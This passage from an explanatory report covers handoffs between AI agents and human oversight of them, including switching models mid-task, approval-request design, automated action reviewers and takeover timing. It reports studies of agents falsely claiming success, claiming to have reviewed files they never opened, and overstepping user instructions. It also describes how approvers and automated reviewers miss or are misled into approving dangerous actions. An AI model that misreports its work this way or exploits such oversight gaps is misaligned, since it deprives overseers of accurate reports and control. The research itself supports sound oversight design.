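
A missing record can also endanger finished work. At 61 of the interruption points, the first agent had already solved the problem, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral preserved the solution 77% of the time when it saw only the files, and at least 93% of the time when it also had any of the records.

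No single kind of record was best on every task. Qwen solved one task only with the full log. It solved another only with the structured notes, because they named the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial fix. On a third task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and Qwen failed with them but succeeded with the summary and with the full log.

### What a misleading record costs

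*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user switches models partway through a task. People often start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or let a strong model do the hard part and a cheap one finish. The researchers tested both directions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and seven switching points, for 58,000 runs in total. The receiving model always kept the sender's edits, and only the record it was given of the sender's work varied.

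Their main measure, quality recovery, is the share of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model that a handoff closes:

quality recovery = 100 × (handoff − weaker alone) ÷ (stronger alone − weaker alone)

Each term on the right is the percentage of tasks solved. Working alone, Luna solved 58.7% and Sol 83.7%. When Sol took over Luna's edits without the log, it solved 79.7%. The quality recovery is therefore 100 × (79.7 − 58.7) ÷ (83.7 − 58.7), or 100 × 21 ÷ 25, which is 84%. (The same sum can be a point or so out for other rows, because the researchers calculated recovery at each switching point and then averaged.)

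| What the receiver gets, besides the edits | Weaker to stronger: Claude | Weaker to stronger: GPT | Stronger to weaker: Claude | Stronger to weaker: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No log | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model that inherited a weak model's full log recovered less than half of the gap. Ganz and colleagues call this limited recovery and its extra cost the "handoff tax". Dropping the log improved the result in both pairs, though for Claude the advantage over the sender's summary was within the margin of error. When a strong model handed off to a weak one, dropping the log did harm. The weak model had to reconstruct what the strong one had worked out, and took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the handoff as it did with the sender's summary.

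In the same study, passing Haiku's full log to Opus cost $1.61 per task and solved 69.2% of tasks. Discarding Haiku's work and having Opus start again cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, and solved 79.2%. Continuing cost more mainly because Opus had to process the long log at every step.

For the GPT pair, continuing with the full log cost $0.36 per task and solved 67.5% of tasks, while restarting cost $0.51 and solved 83.7%. Dropping the log but keeping the edits cost $0.50, with a solve rate four percentage points lower than restarting. The restart figures combine results from separate runs and depend on current prices.

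Restarting isn't always better value. On tasks that would take a person more than an hour, Opus could continue from Haiku's edits, with a summary or no log, for less than it cost to do the whole task itself, and it recovered 65% to 74% of the gap. But there were only about 24 such tasks at each switching point.

### Why a record can save effort and still mislead

The two studies' findings on the full log seem to conflict, but the studies paired senders and successors differently. In KC and Budathoki's main experiment, Qwen was the sender and also one of the three successors, and it solved the most tasks when the successors had only the files. Devstral, which solved the fewest, gained the most from Qwen's log. This fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that a weaker model benefits from a stronger one's log. Ganz and colleagues found that the log did harm when the successor was much stronger than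 the sender, a case KC and Budathoki didn't test.

The clearest result also concerns a different outcome in each paper, effort in KC and Budathoki's and whether the task gets solved in Ganz and colleagues'. A log can improve one and worsen the other. When Sol took over from Luna, runs averaged 17 steps with the log and 25 without it, but the log reduced the share of tasks solved by 12 percentage points.

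A plausible explanation is that the receiver saves effort by not investigating what the record already covers. If the log places the bug in one file, the receiver doesn't search the others. If the log is wrong, the receiver skips the search that would have exposed the mistake. A strong model loses more this way because its own search would probably have been better. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but KC and Budathoki did see successors trust a predecessor's interpretation and continue with an unproductive approach.

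The instructions differed too. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the record as historical evidence and to check important claims. In their standard full-log handoff, Ganz and colleagues did not tell the receiver that the model had changed, so it could mistake the weaker model's reasoning for its own. When they told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, recovery rose from 48% to 55%. This change is easy to make, but dropping the log still led to better recovery.

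Both studies also used coding tasks, in which the edited files hold most of the progress. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes lost history look less harmful than it is. An agent can reread its files, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

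Ganz and colleagues found similar results in smaller tests on other kinds of task. In one, users revealed their requirements over several turns, and a strong Claude model that inherited the full conversation recovered 86% of the gap. In another, agents gathered evidence from the web, and the strong GPT model recovered 95.8%. The researchers didn't try dropping the log in these tests, but in the first, doing so would have removed the earlier requirements. The advice to drop a weak model's log therefore applies only when the receiver can find everything it needs elsewhere.

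### When earlier steps have changed the world

An agent that has paid an invoice can't start over the way a coding agent can by discarding its edits. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The agent suggests invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the agent pays it. Then another model takes over. If it restarts, it may pay twice. It also can't choose another invoice, because the user has confirmed this one, and it can't report success, because nobody has sent the receipt.

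The new model therefore has to distinguish fixed progress from open obligations. Fixed progress includes choices the user has accepted and actions that have taken effect, so INV-42 was already fixed before the payment. Open obligations are what the original request still requires, which here means sending the receipt and checking that it arrived.

Deng and colleagues' method completes only the remaining steps:

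1. Before the new model proposes anything, the system lists the fixed progress and the open obligations, using the request, the history and the tools' own receipts. Nobody can then change the list during that attempt.
2. The new model writes a plan for all the remaining work, practising on a copy of the system if one is available.
3. Software compares the whole plan with the list before the first action that would change anything. It rejects a plan that repeats the payment or omits the receipt.
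4. The system carries out the plan and counts each obligation as met only when a real tool confirms it. Success on the practice copy doesn't count.

The whole plan has to come first because checking each action can stop a second payment but can't reveal that nobody has proposed sending the receipt. Omissions were also the most common fault. Of 43 rejected plans the researchers examined, 25 left out required work.

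They tested the method on five sets of tasks, including retail, airline and office work, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5. When the stronger model simply took over, the average score was 58.9%, hardly better than the 58.5% the weaker model scored alone. Adding the list raised the average to 62.1%, planning all the remaining work in advance raised it to 65.4%, and checking the plan before acting raised it to 70.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did every task from the start, at about three times the cost.

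The method's weak point is that the list can be incomplete. In an audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. The six missing ones were updates that the request implied without naming what to update. Later checks blocked four of these cases, but in the other two the agent reported success with work undone. If a real action fails halfway through the plan, the attempt stops without undoing its effects, and the next attempt needs a new list.

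The receiver may disregard even an accurate list. Li and colleagues examined 114 runs in which structured notes listed an address update as complete, and the model repeated the update in two of them. Tools therefore still need a safeguard, such as an idempotency key, for any action that would do harm if repeated.

### Choosing a record

The firm could also combine short notes with access to the full log, as *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) proposes for coding agents. A new agent starts with brief files on the current state, decisions and open tasks, and reads parts of the log only when it needs them. However, Salle and colleagues found no benefit when they saved an agent's full history to a file and gave its location in the summary. On a research task, two models did about as well as before, and the score of a third fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The firm should therefore put anything essential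 in the notes rather than expect the agent to look it up.

The evidence supports these starting points, though the firm should test them on its own tasks:

| Situation | What to pass on | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has changed nothing outside its own workspace, and its work looks poor | Only the original task: start afresh | Delete the old edits too |
| A stronger model takes over from a weaker one, and the files hold all the progress | The task and the edited files, without the log | Compare the cost with a fresh start |
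| A weaker model takes over from a stronger one | The full log, or the stronger model's summary if the log is too long | Tell the receiver to check important claims |
| Similar models share a long task | Structured notes, with exact test results and errors | Have software fill in every field it can |
| Requirements or evidence exist only in the conversation | The full conversation, or notes that copy them word for word | Don't rely on a free summary |
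| Earlier steps have changed something outside the workspace | Fixed progress, open obligations and anything uncertain | Check the whole plan before the next action |

If several rows apply, the last one takes priority, because a repeated payment usually does more harm than a few wasted steps.

### Replacing the executor halfway through a closure

At H2, the planning agent has told the executor to delete server 4417 and refund €40. On 14 October, `delete_server` switches the server off and schedules its disk for erasure on the 28th. The executor then calls `issue_refund` and gets no reply. It asks the planning agent where to send the confirmation email and learns that it should go to the customer's accountant. After several more attempts to find out about the refund, it wrongly decides that the customer's account is locked. The firm's software replaces it with a stronger model. (All these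 details are invented.)

A fresh start could pay the customer twice. The current state alone would show that the server is off, but would not mention the accountant. The full log would include the accountant, but also the false theory about the locked account, which might stop the new executor from asking the payment service. The last row of the decision table applies, so the firm's software builds this record:

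| Part | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Server 4417 is off, with erasure due on 28 October | `delete_server` |
| Fixed | The confirmation email goes to the customer's accountant | Planning agent's answer |
| Uncertain | The executor requested a €40 refund at 2.14 pm and got no reply | Log of tool calls |
| Open | Establish whether the refund went through, and pay it if not, using the same key | Plan and payment service |
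| Open | Send the confirmation email | Plan |

The conditions from the original record go in unchanged. The theory about the locked account stays in the old log, which the firm keeps in case it has to trace a failure.

The record lists the refund as "uncertain", as a tool's reply should too. Listing it as fixed could leave the customer unpaid, and listing it only as open could lead to a second payment.

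Before the new executor calls any tool that changes something, it submits a plan for the rest of the closure. The software rejects the plan if it omits the email, deletes the server again or requests a refund with a different key. If the payment service still can't confirm what happened, the new executor leaves the refund marked as uncertain and hands it to the engineer.

If the replacement were a weaker model, perhaps because the usual one was overloaded, the firm could add the old executor's summary, marked as unverified. If the old executor had stopped before calling either tool, the firm could discard its work and give the replacement the planning agent's original record, along with the answer about the accountant.

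## Asking a person to approve an action

At H4, the executor asks the on-call engineer to approve each deletion. Her approval protects customers only if she can tell a safe deletion from an unsafe one and has time to do it. Both depend on how the firm designs the request.

### Permission, judgement and missing facts

An agent may need permission, a judgement or a fact from a person, and software often presents all of these as the same yes-or-no prompt. The examples here are invented:

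| What the agent needs | Example | What the person must see | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for an action it may not take alone | "May I delete server 4417?" | The exact action, what it will destroy and whether the firm's conditions hold | Refuse, and know that the refusal stops the action |
| A judgement that the rules don't settle | "The customer wants the server gone today, but her accountant still needs files from it. Which comes first?" | The options and what each would cost | Choose something the agent didn't suggest, or pass the question to someone with more authority |
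| A missing fact | "Has the backup of 4417 finished?" | The source of the fact, such as the backup service's own record | Answer "I don't know" |

Confusing these requests weakens the safeguard. If the executor turns the question about the accountant into "May I delete 4417?", the engineer sees only the option the executor has chosen. If it asks her whether the backup has finished, she may answer from memory, without realising that her answer will trigger a deletion. That question should go to the backup service, as at H2.

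Agents often ask people for judgement or facts. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* relays Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. Claude Code offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asked for diagnostic information in 21%, and was responding to a vague request in 13%.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A driverless car in Austin, Texas, treated the answer to a factual question as permission to drive on. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while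 the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it. But the Waymo had stopped correctly, and it moved off after a worker wrongly answered "No". A worker who knows that "No" will send a car past a line of children has more reason to check carefully than one who seems to be labelling a picture. The software could also have required other evidence before moving off, such as the stop arms folding away.

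A month before the incident, Waymo had told the federal road-safety regulator that it would update the software in 3,067 cars. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator has since begun to question whether the update worked.

The hosting firm can apply the same precaution. If the engineer replies that a backup has finished but the backup service has no record of one, the software should keep the server.

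### What 200 requests a day allow

The executor sends the engineer 200 requests a day. If she spends 40 seconds on each, she can read the request and perhaps glance at the server's name, and reviewing them all takes 2 hours 13 minutes. If she spends five minutes on each, she can open the ticket, check who owns the server and look up the backup, but reviewing them all takes 16 hours 40 minutes, which is more than two full shifts. (Both review times are invented.)

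If three engineers split the day into eight-hour shifts, a new request would arrive about every seven minutes, and careful review would take each engineer about five and a half hours per shift. They also have outages to fix. A firm that sets aside two hours a day for approvals leaves its engineers time only for the 40-second review, whatever its policy requires. If a deletion goes wrong, the firm's records will still show that an engineer approved it.

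Nearly all the requests will be fine. At the invented rates used in the firm's earlier risk calculation, about one in 500 would concern a server with no confirmed backup. If careful review took five minutes per request, the engineers would spend about 42 hours reviewing for each request that concerned such a server.

H4 encourages habituation and automation bias, because approval requests are frequent and reasons to refuse them are rare. Habituation is the tendency to stop noticing a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that automation turns operators into monitors and that people monitor badly when the events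 they are watching for are rare.

### How often people approve

Users of coding agents approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. People may read plans more closely because approving one requires judgement, and plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

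Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts or switched them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Too many requests can therefore leave a system less protected than a few would.

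Users also turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That can be a sensible way to supervise code that the user can still change, but it would not help with a deletion that takes effect before anyone can interrupt.

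### Whether reviewers catch a dangerous command

Approval rates can't show how many bad requests get through, because nobody knows how many of the requests were bad. Anthropic therefore commissioned a controlled study, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

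Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An engineer protecting her own firm's customers has more at stake than the testers did, so she might do better. The decline over a session is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. The decline may instead have occurred because the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

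In another respect, the testers had the easier job, because the danger was visible in the text of the command. The engineer at the hosting firm may get no such sign, so the firm's assumed miss rate of 20% looks optimistic unless the firm changes what she sees.

### How a request can mislead

Even an engineer who reads every word of an approval request can approve the wrong deletion, because the agent writes the request. The agent might call the deletion "cleaning up 4417", report a check it never made, or leave out a fact that would change her answer.

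Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it has not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. He examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. The table gives the share of failures in which the agent claimed success:

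| Kind of task | Failures with a false claim of success |
|---|---|
| Airline | 45% |
| Retail | 47% to 48% |
| Telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result | 3% |

These figures are shares of failures; across all the conversations, about 6% ended in a false success. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The low telecom figure suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani cautions that telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

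In a second test, coding agents had to record in a database whether they had succeeded or failed. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded an outcome. This test used older models, and the figure excludes agent designs that always record success.

Newer models still make such claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, the agents left files unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the unopened files.

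The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A language model judged the wording of the reports, but the count of unopened files came from the logs.

Both studies examined final reports rather than requests for approval. But a request at H4 contains the same kind of report, because the executor describes the checks it made before asking. If the executor falsely reports a finished backup, the engineer can check with the backup service. An omission is harder to catch, because a request that leaves out the age of a stale backup contains no false statement to check.

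### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it improves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about actions with serious or unclear consequences | The engineer has more time for each request | Nobody looks at the actions that the rules treat as routine |
| Take the evidence from its source | A false summary does less damage | It covers only facts that some system records, and someone has to build the connection |
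| Add a delay or a way to undo the action | People can correct a wrong approval | Closures take longer, and sent emails and payments stay sent |
| Add a second human reviewer | The second may notice what the first missed | Review takes twice the time, and each may rely on the other |
| Use an automated reviewer | Every action gets the same attention | It can misread what people have authorised, and attackers can mislead it |

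OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the usual way to reduce the number of requests, which is to let low-risk actions go ahead and stop riskier ones for review. At the hosting firm, software can already allow deletions that meet every condition and block those that don't. The engineer would then see only the closures that the rules can't settle. If there were 12 a day (an invented figure), she could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. She should also check a few routine deletions each week, because a mistake in the rules would otherwise go unnoticed.

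OpenAI also lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, which is a riskier way to reduce approval requests. If the engineer approved "deletions" at nine in the morning, her approval would cover later deletions of servers she had never heard of.

Anthropic has some evidence for withholding an agent's explanations from whoever reviews its actions. Its automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the company tried including the explanations and the tools' replies, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the reviewer. The hosting firm's engineer does need one of the tools' replies, the backup's status, but she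 can get it directly from the backup service.

A delay between approval and action helps if someone uses it to reconsider. For example, when a firm waits 14 days before erasing a disk, the engineer who approved the erasure can withdraw her approval during that time.

A second human reviewer may add little. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%. Anthropic's study suggests the real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. Its automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the automated reviewer's. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they have different evidence, such as the customer's account history.

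### Automated reviewers

That automated reviewer caught 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6%, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own approval mode and a model graded the harm.

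An automated reviewer also interrupts people less. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, reported by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

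OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own reviewer. OpenAI's caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

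Consent is harder to judge in a chain of agents because, to the reviewer watching one agent, an order from the previous agent looks like a user's instruction. Anthropic therefore also checks each task when one agent delegates it to another, while the user's original request is still visible. The hosting firm would need such a check at H2.

This kind of reviewer would not by itself protect the firm's backups. The executor's proposal to delete 4417 would match the customer's request to close 4417. The reviewer would not see the backup service's reply, because Anthropic leaves such replies out of the reviewer's input. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes who decides without widening the agent's access. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled it into approving commands and that it does not guarantee security.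 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include deleting a customer's server.

The hosting firm could use an automated reviewer for the executor's everyday commands and keep the direct backup check for every deletion. The engineer would decide the dozen unclear closures.

### Rewriting the request at H4

Suppose a customer with two servers writes, "Please close my old server." The executor picks server 4502 and sends the engineer this request:

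> Server 4502, closing date reached, backup done. OK to delete?

Every statement in the request is true, and she would probably approve it. But the request does not mention that the executor guessed which server the customer meant. Anthropic records a similar case in its incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name.

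Bellay and colleagues suggest that an agent should record why an action complies with policy, what evidence supports that and why the evidence is enough. The firm's software could build most of such a record without the agent (all the details are invented):

| Part of the request | What the engineer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Switch off server 4502 now and erase its disk on 28 October | The pending call to `delete_server` |
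| Why a person must decide | The customer has two servers, and the ticket doesn't identify one | The firm's approval rules |
| Customer's words | "Please close my old server." | Original ticket |
| Server 4502 | Opened in 2021; 1,900 visitors yesterday | Server records |
| Server 4530 | Opened in 2023; no visitors since June | Server records |
| Backup of 4502 | Complete at 2.05 pm, with no changes since | Backup service |
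| If the deletion is wrong | The customer's site goes offline, but staff can restore it until 28 October | Deletion policy |
| Executor's reason, unverified | "4502 is the older of the two" | Executor |
| Possible answers | Delete 4502; keep both and ask the customer; pass to a colleague | The firm's approval rules |
| If nobody answers by 4 pm | Both servers stay on, and the request goes to the next engineer | The firm's approval rules |

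The engineer can now see that "old" might mean the server nobody uses any more. The executor asked for permission, but it needed a fact that only the customer can supply. She should therefore keep both servers and ask the customer which one "old" means.

The executor's reason comes near the end so that the approver reads the evidence first. No answer is preselected, because a highlighted "Delete" button would encourage the habit the firm is trying to prevent.

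## Handing control to a person

When the executor gets stuck on a closure, it hands the whole job to the on-call engineer at H5. Unlike an approval request, which can wait for her answer, the job may continue while she reads about it.

### The time a takeover needs

A takeover has four stages. The engineer has to notice that something needs her, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. She prevents the loss only if:

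time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left before the loss

Suppose a customer who is moving to another company asks the hosting firm to erase her disk at once, so the usual 14-day wait doesn't apply. `delete_server` leaves 15 minutes in which someone can cancel. The executor orders the erasure at 2 pm. Moments later, the backup service withdraws its confirmation because it has found damaged files in the copy. The executor can't resolve this and alerts the engineer. The table shows how long she takes with a clear record and with a poor one (all the figures are invented):

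| Stage | What the engineer does | Clear record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the alert and opens it | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Understand | Works out that an erasure is pending and the backup is bad | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decide | Weighs the customer's request against the damaged files | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Act | Cancels the erasure | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | | 14 minutes | 23 minutes |

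She has a minute to spare with the clear record, but with the poor one she is still reading when the tool erases the disk, 11 minutes after she opened the alert.

One minute is a thin margin. She will be too late if the executor spends two minutes trying to repair the backup before alerting her, if she is in the middle of another takeover, or if she has to ask a colleague for the right to cancel.

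The times also vary from case to case. Suppose the figures for the clear record are averages, with standard deviations of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes. If the stages vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 3 minutes. If the total is normally distributed, she would miss the deadline about 37% of the time. She would need about 19 minutes to finish in time in 95% of cases, so the firm can't rely on her to stop an erasure that becomes final in 15 minutes.

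### Why watching leaves people unprepared

Designers often automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this gives the person a task that only someone already controlling the process could do well. In the industrial plants that supply most of her examples, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

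Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, and the job then calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automation can also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until nobody can control it.

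The hosting firm's engineer doesn't have to watch the executor all day, so her attention has less chance to wander. But she starts each takeover without knowing the state of the job. If the executor has handled every closure for a year, she may also have forgotten how to do one by hand.

People can still be a useful backup. Neogi and colleagues point out that the research often cited against human monitors found them poor at passive monitoring, not at monitoring in general. They also cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction. A firm that removed people altogether would lose their ability to deal with problems nobody had planned for.

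### Touching the controls and knowing what is happening

Research on automated cars has measured how long some of these stages take. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or looking at something else. In *Takeover time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A designer who planned for the average would leave many drivers too little time.

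These figures measure when a driver starts to control the car, which can be well before they understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter tested understanding separately in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed people traffic videos lasting up to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the other cars more accurately after longer videos, with little gain beyond 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

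A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still misjudge how fast the next car is approaching. The participants in Lu's study only watched videos, so the exact times may differ on a road. The hosting firm should expect a similar but longer gap, lasting minutes, between when its engineer clicks "Take over" and when she understands what she has taken over.

### The crash in Tempe

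On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take control in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
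|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
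| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the operator as she steers | Takes the wheel |

The car had detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but it never predicted her path correctly. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her movement history and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

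Uber suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking might make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

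The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

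Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that it was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car recognised the emergency, would probably have come too late for her to avoid the pedestrian.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. The company relied on its operators to respond promptly without making sure they would, as Boeing had with its pilots.

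After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, phased out the suppression of braking and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. It also kept Volvo's safety systems switched on. These changes reduce the harm when an operator reacts late, whatever the reason.

### A deadline with a fallback

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes a different approach to takeovers. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over. When the car needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", and the following rules apply:

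- The car keeps driving during the demand.
- If the driver doesn't respond, the car must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds.
- If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach.
- After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre at once.

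When a handover is planned, for example before a motorway exit, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. A car that holds 130 km/h during a 10-second demand covers about 361 metres. Braking at the regulation's usual limit of 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the demand would have to start more than half a kilometre before the exit.

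The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs help. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. When the car asks the driver to take over, it switches off any film or game on its own screens.

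The regulation deals better with a driver who never responds than with one who responds too soon. Holding the steering wheel in response to a demand isn't enough to switch the system off, because the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. But a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening, and can still override the system by steering firmly. Ten seconds is also less than the 20 seconds at which people in Lu's study were still improving their judgement of speed.

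The regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent, and allows it to use its full braking power. Uber's car left the most urgent cases to the operator, although she had the least time to deal with them. The comparison is limited because Uber was testing an unfinished system on city streets, while the regulation applies to approved cars on much simpler roads.

The 4-second and 10-second limits come from a version of UN Regulation No. 157 that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four supplements adopted by June 2025 without mentioning a change to these limits. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving and amended about 90 existing regulations. The European Commission's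 *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) listed No. 157 among the regulations due for amendment and described the general aim as making existing rules work for automated vehicles, including those without manual controls.

### What hospitals learned from I-PASS

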